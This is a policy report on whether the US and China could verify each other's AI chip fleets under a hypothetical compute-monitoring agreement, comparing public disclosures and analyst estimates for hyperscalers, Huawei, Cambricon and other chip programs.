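# Unequal Verifiability of US Hyperscalers and Chinese State-Linked AI Chip Programs

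## What would each side have to prove about its AI chips?

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. The United States and China have no agreement that limits or monitors advanced AI. Such an agreement would probably cover computer chips, and each government would want to check the other's. Publicly traded American technology companies publish a good deal about their data centers. Huawei, China's best-known designer of AI chips, publishes much less, and the Chinese state funds, directs or shields many of the country's chip programs. Some people conclude that the United States would expose itself under such an agreement while China could hide.

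### Why chips, and how to count them

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms and carry them across a border unseen, but computing power comes from machines that fill buildings. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a training cluster as a physical industrial installation of thousands of advanced chips that draw power, need networks and cooling, and come from a concentrated supply chain. A large training run also leaves evidence while it is still going on, before anyone can use the finished model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) argues that states are more likely to accept rules they can check, and that a useful check gives warning before a cheater gains any meaningful advantage.

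Governments worry about what AI models can do, and chips are only a proxy for that. As algorithms improve, developers can get more out of the same hardware, so a training run that stays under a legal limit may still produce a model the limit was meant to catch. Developers can also add abilities after training by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Daley accepts both points but defends monitoring training as a feasible near-term warning indicator that negotiators would have to revise.

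The chips in question are AI accelerators, which are designed for the arithmetic AI uses, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the most widely used. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend do the same work at different speeds, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing power. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Amazon rates its Trainium2 at about 667 trillion, so one Trainium2 counts as 0.67 of an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as somewhere between 0.75 and 0.8 of an H100.

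The unit is rough because it leaves out memory, the speed of the links between chips and software quality, so two fleets of equal size on paper can train at quite different rates. The ratios also shift with the number format, since some chips gain more than others from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Negotiators would have to write a conversion table into the agreement and would no doubt argue over it.

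Even so, a government that knows how many H100-equivalents its rival has can estimate the largest training run the rival could complete by a given date. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Chips spend much of a long run waiting for data. If they average 40 percent of their rated speed, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is a little over three months for 30,000 H100-equivalents, or one month for 100,000.

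### The reference case

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, proposes a deliberately demanding hypothetical agreement. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers, and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI, and each government would get advance warning of the other's large training runs.

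Laws in both countries would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it would ask for managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

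Daley does not claim that the two governments want this bargain. It makes sense only if both expect development to continue, neither thinks a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and being surprised would hurt them more than secrecy would help them. A government that believed a large lead would be decisive would have little reason to warn its rival of anything, and no monitoring technology could give it one.

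To check compliance, each side would need to know four things about the other:

- How many chips exist. A country's stock is what it has made and imported, less what it has exported, lost or scrapped. Without that total, nobody can tell whether the declared clusters account for all the chips.
- Who holds them. A developer could split one large run among several firms or countries so that each part stayed under the threshold, and only someone who could connect the parts would notice. Owner and user may also differ: a company can own chips in a third country and rent them to a developer from a fourth. The agreement would have to assign every such chip to somebody.
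- Where they are. Inspectors can visit only places they know about. Location also bears on capability, because a big training run needs fast links between its chips, and 50,000 chips in one building are worth more for that purpose than the same number in fifty.
- What they run. The same cluster can train a new model, answer customers' questions or process intelligence reports. Counting its chips does not settle which.

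Wasil and colleagues reduce the possible violations to two, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. Hiding a data center means falsifying the number, holder or location of its chips, but a state can report all three accurately and still run a forbidden training job in a known data center. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors inside the building would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect such a run.

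Everything on the list has military or commercial value beyond the agreement. Daley points out that a monitor who sees inventories, utilization and network traffic could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. American and Chinese officials would have the same reason to resist disclosing this information.

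### Correctness and completeness

Suppose each state begins with a fleet declaration, a formal statement of the accelerators held by companies under its jurisdiction or control. The other side then has to establish that the declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Both terms come from nuclear safeguards.

Correctness is the easier of the two to prove, if inspectors have access. They can choose declared racks of chips at random and compare them with the list. If one rack in twenty did not match its entry, a random check of 59 racks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch, even in a huge fleet.

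Inspectors cannot detect an undeclared building by sampling declared racks, however many they check. To test whether a declaration is complete, they need outside evidence, such as factory output, customs records, electricity use, satellite images and human sources. They also have to decide how many missing chips they can tolerate. In a hypothetical fleet of three million H100-equivalents, a declaration that covered 99 percent would omit 30,000 chips, enough at the rate above to pass 10^26 operations in a little over three months. With a threshold ten times higher, the same chips would need more than two and a half years. The tolerable gap therefore depends on where negotiators set the threshold, and the agreement may need much less than a perfect declaration.

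Both countries would have trouble proving that they had declared all their chips. The United States also has military and intelligence computing that its companies do not advertise, and American firms own chips abroad.

### The companies

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four American companies discussed throughout this report, are hyperscalers, meaning they run data centers on the largest scale. Oracle is also a hyperscaler. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which it uses for its own models and rents to others. Amazon, the largest seller of cloud computing, designs Trainium chips and also buys many Nvidia chips. Microsoft rents out computing through Azure, mostly on Nvidia chips, and has a smaller line of its own chips called Maia. Meta uses its AI chips mainly for its own services and models. All of these companies are listed on American stock exchanges.

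On the Chinese side, Huawei is a telecommunications and electronics company that is not publicly traded. It designs the Ascend chips, builds them into large computing systems and runs a cloud business. Alibaba, an e-commerce group, has China's largest cloud business, and its unit T-Head designs accelerators. Cambricon, a specialist chip designer, grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. SMIC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other firms design, including Huawei's. A state-linked chip program is chip design or production that a government funds, directs or shields, whoever formally owns the company. Alibaba, Cambricon and SMIC are publicly traded, so companies do not divide neatly by country into open and closed.

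American hyperscalers get most of their accelerators from Nvidia or from their own designers, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, has made most of them. Outside sellers and manufacturers, some of them in other countries, therefore hold records that could help in counting the chips. China is moving toward chips that Chinese firms design and make at home. AsiaOne, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under license, as Chinese firms built up their own supply. Bessent took this as a sign of American advantage and thought China "probably many years behind." But it also makes Chinese chips harder to count, because American sellers have no sales records for the domestic chips that replace imports.

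### The asymmetry claim

In its strongest form, the argument that the imbalance stands in the way of an agreement has three steps.

1. US fleets are visible. The companies answer to shareholders, regulators, local planning boards and a press that follows them closely. Chinese analysts could hold an American declaration against a public record that Washington did not write. To hide a large cluster, a company would need the silence of its builders, lenders, suppliers and staff.
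2. Chinese fleets are not. Huawei owes outside investors no comparable account of itself, a growing share of the chips never crosses a border, and the state can keep information out of public view. American analysts would have little independent evidence to set beside a Chinese declaration.
3. Equal rules therefore give unequal assurance. Both governments would sign the same text and file the same forms. Beijing would come away knowing roughly whether Washington was complying, and Washington would know what Beijing had chosen to declare.

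Washington could not tell an honest Chinese declaration from a false one. In Daley's case, where warning is all that either side gets, this would ruin the bargain even if China did not intend to cheat. The problem is worse for a government that believes it is ahead, because that government gives up the more valuable information.

Each step can be disputed, and the sections that follow test them. American companies may disclose more about money than about chips. Intelligence services may have a good view of a fleet that the public cannot see. Inspections might close the gap in assurance, but Chinese officials could fairly object that they would then be granting more access than the Americans. Daley cautions that some objections will expose real defects in a monitoring scheme, while others will come from opponents who treat any imaginable evasion as proof that verification is hopeless. Measuring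 the size of the gap against a particular threshold separates the two kinds of objection.

### Where the diplomacy stands

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, officials from both countries held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls their first AI dialogue. US officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

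The state visit produced two results on AI, a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House did not define "incident" and quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, as insisting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." A jointly controlled secretariat of the kind Daley describes would be hard to reconcile with that position.

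Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two governments would use the dialogue to share methods of testing models and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure involves checking anything, since each government would choose what to pass on.

The Shenzhen talks on November 19 added little in public. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, found one line on AI in China's official account, a call for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep the technology "always under human control." Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department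 had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Beijing has not agreed to any of these US rules.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side could check. The paper, by Chinese and Western authors, appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It describes some of the available mechanisms as more mature than others and calls for more testing, with officials and industry involved.

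As of December 5, 2026, the United States and China had no agreement to count, declare, limit or inspect AI chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's report suggested that they would have to settle tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce there.

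## How much do public documents reveal about each side's chips?

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta do not publish inventories of their AI accelerators, and neither does Huawei. Outsiders have to estimate the numbers from company accounts, price reports, satellite images and occasional remarks by executives. The most detailed public attempt is by the research organization Epoch AI, which estimates how many accelerators the main designers have sold. A companion project, *AI Chip Owners*, estimates which companies ended up with them.

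In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of leading accelerators was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It attributes 71 percent of that stock to the five US hyperscalers and just over 5 percent to Chinese companies.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a 90 percent interval for most of the underlying numbers, meaning a range that Epoch thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. Epoch calculates these ranges by running its model thousands of times with different plausible prices, profit margins and mixes of chip models. The top of a typical range is about twice the bottom. Epoch is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, though both companies are American.

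### Nvidia chips and their buyers

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power and reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. To estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, Epoch AI uses executives' statements on earnings calls to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each part by an estimated price. The revenue was $111 billion from February to October 2025. An H100 or H200 cost somewhere between $22,000 and $30,000 that year, and a newer Blackwell chip between $33,000 and $49,000.

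In a rare direct count in late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Hopper figure is 8 percent too high and its Blackwell figure is 15 percent too low, but its combined total is within 3 percent of Huang's.

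The match with Huang's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI (2026) knew that figure when it chose its price assumptions. After a bug fix in January 2026, its model estimated more Hoppers than Huang had announced. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the estimate back down.

Huang's slide also listed 6 million Blackwells instead of 3 million because he counted both pieces of silicon in each package. A fleet declaration that did not define "chip" could be wrong by a factor of two without anyone lying.

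Assigning the chips to owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI takes its breakdown by buyer from analysts. Bloomberg's attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google's parent company. Omdia, a research firm, estimated 485,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft in 2024 and 224,000 for Meta. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, but Epoch AI had no new breakdown for most of 2025, so it carried the old shares forward and adjusted them to fit Nvidia's quarterly remarks and each buyer's capital spending.

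Capital spending is only a rough guide to how many AI chips a company buys. Microsoft spent about $110 billion in 2025 and Meta $72 billion, but neither company says how much went on AI chips. Meta announced in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year but never confirmed that it had. These examples suggest that American companies disclose more about money than about chips.

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and does little else, is an exception. In a March 2025 filing with the US securities regulator, it reported having 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2024. It has updated the megawatts every quarter since, and Epoch can convert them into chip counts because each chip model draws a known amount of power. Epoch's estimate of CoreWeave's working fleet at the end of 2025 ranges from 758,000 to 805,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent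 either side of the midpoint. If the hyperscalers published the same two numbers, most of the guesswork about their fleets would disappear.

### Working out Google's TPU count

Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than any other company, mostly in TPUs. It does not disclose how many TPUs it has. Google designs the overall chip, and Broadcom, also a listed American company, completes the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Google's purchases are therefore included in Broadcom's accounts, combined with those of other customers.

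The estimate for 2025 goes like this:

1. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was almost exactly $20 billion in its fiscal year, which ended on November 2.
2. About 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. The rest was networking equipment. Broadcom gave the 65 percent for one quarter, and Epoch AI assumes that it held for the year.
3. Google accounted for about 90 percent of the custom accelerators, which leaves $11.7 billion. This share is an estimate, though other analysts also put Google's spending between $11 billion and $13 billion.
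4. Dividing $11.7 billion by the price of a TPU gives the number of TPUs.

The last step, converting spending into a chip count, is uncertain because Google buys several models at very different prices. The TPU v7, the newest in 2025, cost about $12,000, while the smaller v6e cost about $4,100. Google's spending would have bought 975,000 chips if they were all v7s, or 2.85 million if they were all v6es. The product mix alone can therefore change the count by a factor of almost three.

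Google bought both models, along with the v5p at about $6,000. Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025. At that volume, $11.7 billion would mean an average price of $5,850. The researchers relied heavily on conversations with industry experts to estimate the mix of models. A Chinese official could not check those conversations and would have no particular reason to trust them.

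The prices are estimates too. Epoch's researchers add up what a TPU costs to make, including its silicon, memory and packaging, and then assume that Broadcom keeps about 60 percent of the sale price as gross profit. The manufacturing cost is then the other 40 percent, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500. The researchers consider any margin from 50 to 65 percent plausible, which would put the price of the same chip between $10,000 and about $14,300. One semiconductor research firm estimated the v7's price at only $8,000. At that price, $11.7 billion would buy nearly 1.5 million of them.

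The choice between the v7 and the v6e affects the estimate of computing power less than it affects the chip count. A v7 equals about 2.3 H100s. Google rates the v6e at 918 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.93 of an H100. The $11.7 billion would buy about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in v7s or 2.6 million in v6es, a difference of less than a fifth. Older TPUs provide much less computing power per dollar, so the estimate depends heavily on when production moved to newer models. When Epoch AI revised those dates and Broadcom's margins in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5 percent and their computing power by 36 percent.

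The estimate for all the TPUs Google had acquired by the end of 2025 is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The width of that interval, 1.4 million, is greater than the total Epoch attributes to China.

The method is also getting harder to use. In 2025 Google was nearly the only large buyer of Broadcom's custom accelerators. By the third quarter of Broadcom's 2026 fiscal year, six customers accounted for most of the growth in its AI revenue, according to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*. Google is also no longer the only owner of TPUs. The AI developer Anthropic ordered $21 billion of the v7 in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expected Anthropic to take between 10 and 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. Google and Anthropic have confirmed that Anthropic wants at least a million TPUs, according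 to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7*. That number includes TPUs Anthropic will rent, and it covers only one customer's plans, not the size of Google's fleet.

### How Amazon corrected the estimate for Trainium2

In early January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On February 5, Amazon told investors that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate had been too high by a factor of 1.8, and the researchers adopted Amazon's number in March.

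One estimate of Amazon's total stock of Trainium2 chips started from two large data center sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, which Amazon built mainly for Anthropic. Based on satellite images and Amazon's own statements, the sites held an estimated total of about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2s, respectively, at the end of 2025. Calculating Amazon's whole stock required two more numbers, which satellite images could not provide. The first was the share of Anthropic's Trainium2s located at these sites, later estimated at 70 to 85 percent, partly from an analyst's report. The second was Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s, for which there was only a rough guess of 60 to 90 percent.

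The 1.03 million chips at the two sites imply a total of about 1.35 million at the top of both ranges and about 2.46 million at the bottom. Amazon's figure is near the lower total, and the original estimate was close to the higher one.

The satellite evidence may have been accurate, in which case the two sites held nearly three quarters of Amazon's Trainium2s and the images gave a sound minimum for the total. The researchers erred in extrapolating from the buildings they could see to the whole fleet. An inspector checking whether a declaration is complete would face the same difficulty.

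Analyst reports were no more reliable as a group. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Together with the roughly 300,000 from 2024, that almost exactly matches the total Amazon announced. Omdia estimated that Amazon had installed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips (Inferentia is an older Amazon line) in 2024, while figures from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, imply closer to half a million. Before Amazon's announcement, an outsider could not have known which firm to believe.

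Amazon said that the chips had "landed", which could mean that they were running or only that they had arrived, and the number appeared outside the quarterly financial tables. The statement was still much better than any outside estimate, and it carries some weight because a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors. But a Chinese analyst who didn't trust Amazon would have to rely on the researchers' reworked model, which gave a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million chips.

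Amazon has given no count for the newer Trainium3, and in February 2026 Epoch left it out of its totals for lack of evidence. Microsoft has disclosed little about its Maia chips. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own accelerators, but most of them are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's power.

### The disagreement over Huawei's output

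Huawei has no listed partner like Broadcom whose accounts would reveal what Huawei buys. For the Ascend, Epoch's researchers collect figures reported by analysts and journalists and choose among them, rather than building a revenue model.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend chip production vary widely. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000, the investment research firm Bernstein at 700,000, and SemiAnalysis at 805,000. The estimates also differ on how many of the chips were 910Bs and how many were the newer 910C, which has more than twice the computing power. The last column of the table converts chips to H100-equivalents at the rates Epoch's figures imply, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

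| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 | about 530,000 |

Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's estimates for Huawei differ by 15 percent in number of chips but by over 40 percent in computing power, because SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei had largely switched to the 910C.

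Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 could cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Until recently Huawei depended on TSMC for the main silicon of its Ascends and on foreign suppliers for memory, and it could keep assembling accelerators from imported parts. If the department left those out, both figures could be right, with 200,000 measuring what China can make alone and 805,000 measuring Huawei's total output of accelerators. An agreement that limits computing power would need the total. The department also administers the export controls meant to hold Huawei back, and a reason to want its definition in writing is that a low figure reflects well on its work.

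Epoch's researchers sided with SemiAnalysis because its work on the 910C was far more detailed than the other estimates, which they knew only from press reports. Their 90 percent interval for Huawei in 2025 runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. It looks narrower than the interval for Google's TPUs, but Bernstein's estimate of about 390,000 and the Commerce Department's estimate both fall outside it. The narrow range reflects confidence in one firm's account of Huawei. The researchers had no number from Huawei to show which analysts were right, whereas Amazon eventually supplied one for Trainium2.

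They also assume that Huawei sold everything it made, and they assign every Ascend to "China" without naming an owner. The public record therefore shows almost nothing about how many Ascends each owner has. Satellite images and company statements do allow estimates for some individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts one Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

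### Cambricon publishes what Google does not

Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, says in its annual report for 2025 that it made 127,673 units and sold 117,436. Google publishes neither figure for its TPUs.

The report also gives growth rates, which imply that Cambricon made about 25,000 units and sold about 39,000 in 2024. Those totals include small, cheap chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI excludes them using Cambricon's revenue by business line and concludes that the company sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, in 2025.

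Part of that reasoning is doubtful. The researchers treat the 25,000 units made in 2024 as Siyuan 590s and the other 14,000 units sold as small chips. But the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products, and the company could have sold the extra units from stock. This matters little for 2025, when the correction for small chips is only about 7,000 units.

A separate check supports the 2024 figure of 25,000 chips. Cambricon disclosed that one unnamed customer brought in 79 percent of its revenue that year. Press reports said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was buying about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, which is 80 percent of that figure.

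Computing power is harder to estimate than the number of chips. Based on its reported 8-bit speed, the Siyuan 590 is equal to 0.26 of an H100, but a slide attributed to a Cambricon founder gives a 16-bit speed that would make it 0.35. The 2025 sales therefore come to between 29,000 and 38,000 H100-equivalents.

At least one Chinese chip company, Cambricon, publishes production figures, but its output is much smaller than Huawei's. Epoch estimates that Huawei produced at least 14 times as much computing power in 2025. The gap may narrow, since Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026. If it does, and Cambricon keeps reporting in the same way, a larger share of China's domestic production will be on the public record.

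### Shares are much more certain than totals

Five American companies hold about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, or 71 percent of a total of 20 million. The Chinese figure was 244,000 at the beginning of 2024 and is now about 1.1 million, or 1.16 million in a version of Epoch's estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

The American lead would remain even if the estimates were far off. The Chinese total leaves out chips smuggled into China, for which the top of Epoch AI's range is 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the US figure were halved, the Chinese figure doubled, and those 1.6 million then added to it, the five American companies would still have almost twice as much computing power as all Chinese companies together.

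The totals are much less secure. An error of about 8 percent in the American figure would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole Chinese figure. Errors of that order have happened. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents. The Trainium2 mistake amounted to about 0.7 million for one chip model at one company. Neither correction changed anyone's view of who was ahead, but either would matter a great deal to an inspector looking for a hidden cluster.

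A cluster of 30,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. That is 0.2 percent of the American companies' fleets and 2.7 percent of the Chinese total, so to rule out a hidden cluster of that size, Beijing would need to know the American fleets more than ten times as precisely, in percentage terms, as Washington would need to know China's. If the threshold were ten times higher, the tolerances would be about 2 percent and 27 percent. Public estimates are too imprecise to meet either one, since the interval for Google's TPUs is 1.4 million H100-equivalents wide and estimates of Huawei's 2025 output span about half a million.

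Chinese analysts can learn from public documents roughly how large American fleets are and how fast they are growing, but they cannot use those documents to confirm that an American declaration is complete. This weakens the first step of the asymmetry claim, that American fleets are visible. In absolute terms, more chips could be hidden in American fleets simply because those fleets are so much bigger.

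Washington has a different problem, which is worse in one respect. Outsiders can catch mistakes in estimates of American chips by comparing several independent records, including Nvidia's and Broadcom's revenue, capital spending and company statements. For Huawei, they have only a handful of analysts, whose methods are mostly private and who may be relying on one another, so a narrow range of estimates can still be wrong.

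Both totals are also incomplete. The American total omits Microsoft's and Meta's own accelerators, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The Chinese total omits chips from Cambricon and other small designers, smuggled chips, and any computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Some of what outsiders know about China's fleet comes from American company accounts. Of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 0.7 million are Ascends and 0.4 million are Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally. The Nvidia figure is based on the company's reported sales in China and on reported prices for the models it designed for that market. The most important of these was the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100s by rated speed. It argues that the H20 may outperform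 an H100 when running models to answer users' questions, because its memory is unusually fast.

### What the newer figures add

Estimates for the end of 2025 are already out of date. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is nearly twice the Chinese total for the end of 2025.

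The Chinese total could also jump. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so admitting them would add more than half of the total Epoch attributed to China a year earlier. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

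In October 2026 Epoch's researchers released an estimate that traces accelerators to countries, using customs records and domestic production instead of sales to known owners. By this estimate, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Chinese share is about twice that in the ownership data. Differences in dates and definitions may explain some of the gap, and smuggling may explain more. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings Chinese holdings at the end of 2025 to nearly 9 percent of the world total. Two methods that rely on different records would then roughly agree on China's share, which is stronger evidence for that share than either method provides alone.

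Inspectors cannot tell from country totals which buildings to visit. Epoch AI also maps large data centers, but in early 2026 the map covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's "China" category covers companies based in the country, whoever owns them, so it cannot show how many chips the government controls.

Public documents reveal least about what the chips are doing, even in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American AI developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI is the only one that has disclosed its capacity over time, in gigawatts of electricity. The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among the laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

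The two countries' public records differ most on future plans. Federal Reserve economists (2026) used Epoch's data to chart existing AI clusters and those planned through 2030. They treated the figures for China's existing clusters as minimums, citing limited coverage and a general lack of transparency about the country's computing infrastructure. They left China out of the chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

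## Why do Chinese chip programs disclose less?

Cambricon publishes its chip output while Huawei and Google do not, so nationality alone cannot explain the difference in disclosure. Huawei may say little because it has no outside shareholders to report to, because the Chinese state prefers silence, or because it fears that disclosure would expose it to US sanctions. The reason matters for an agreement. Beijing could order more disclosure, but if the reason is fear of sanctions, only Washington could remove it.

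### Who owns the companies

Huawei has never sold shares to the public. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 1 percent or less, and a trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of employees. The employees receive dividends from what Huawei calls virtual shares, but they cannot sell these shares to outsiders. They also elect a commission that chooses the board.

Two American researchers, Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke, argued in 2019 that Huawei's employee shareholding is a profit-sharing scheme and that the union committee is the real owner. They reasoned that the company might be state-owned in effect if its union works like others in China, which answer to a national federation led by the Communist Party. Huawei replied that the committee is only a legal vehicle and has no say in running the business. Public documents do not settle the dispute, but on either account, no outside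 shareholder can press Huawei for better reporting.

Huawei publishes audited annual accounts. It reported 2024 revenue of 862 billion yuan (nearly $120 billion), divided among a few large businesses. The accounts don't list the Ascend line separately, so they give no basis for estimating chip numbers.

Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* for fiscal 2026 describes the company as registered in the Cayman Islands, with shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. Alibaba files an annual report with the same US regulator as Google, but it discloses chip numbers only when it chooses. It has announced that more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu accelerators run on its public cloud and that over 60 percent of T-Head's computing capacity serves outside customers. TrendForce (2026) carried a report that T-Head had shipped 470,000 chips in total. Both chip counts could be true, but Alibaba has not said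 where up to 370,000 of those chips are.

SMIC is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and its largest shareholders include a state-owned telecommunications group and the national chip investment fund. It reports its capacity, shipments and utilization every quarter, measured in wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. The state formally owns far more of SMIC than of Huawei, yet SMIC publishes more about what it makes.

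| Company | Publicly traded | State shareholding | Regular production figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | No | None declared | None |
| Alibaba, owner of T-Head | New York and Hong Kong | Small stakes in some subsidiaries | None, only occasional totals |
| SMIC | Hong Kong and Shanghai | Among the largest holders | Wafers, every quarter |
| Cambricon | Shanghai | Minority, through the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Chips, every year |
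| Google | New York | None | None |

Among the four Chinese companies in the table, the listed ones disclose more and the state-owned ones do not disclose less, though four companies are too few to prove a rule. The table therefore does not fit a division between listed American companies and state-owned Chinese ones. Cambricon publishes unit figures because Chinese securities rules require listed manufacturers to provide a table of units made, sold and in stock. US rules contain no such general requirement.

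### What recent listings have revealed

T-Head may soon have to publish more because it is seeking a Hong Kong listing. It applied confidentially on September 11, 2026, and Alibaba disclosed the application two months later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026). By early December, T-Head had neither listed nor published a prospectus. Alibaba currently owns all of T-Head and expects to keep control.

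According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026), Alibaba wants to list T-Head separately so that investors can judge it on its own merits. That is hard to do now, and Alibaba reported a reorganization involving T-Head and its cloud group in the quarter that ended in June. The wish to raise money seems to have prompted more disclosure already. Chen's *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (2026) reported that the company released details of its Zhenwu 810E, including its 96 gigabytes of memory, just as rumors of a listing spread. On January 1, Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, also applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong.

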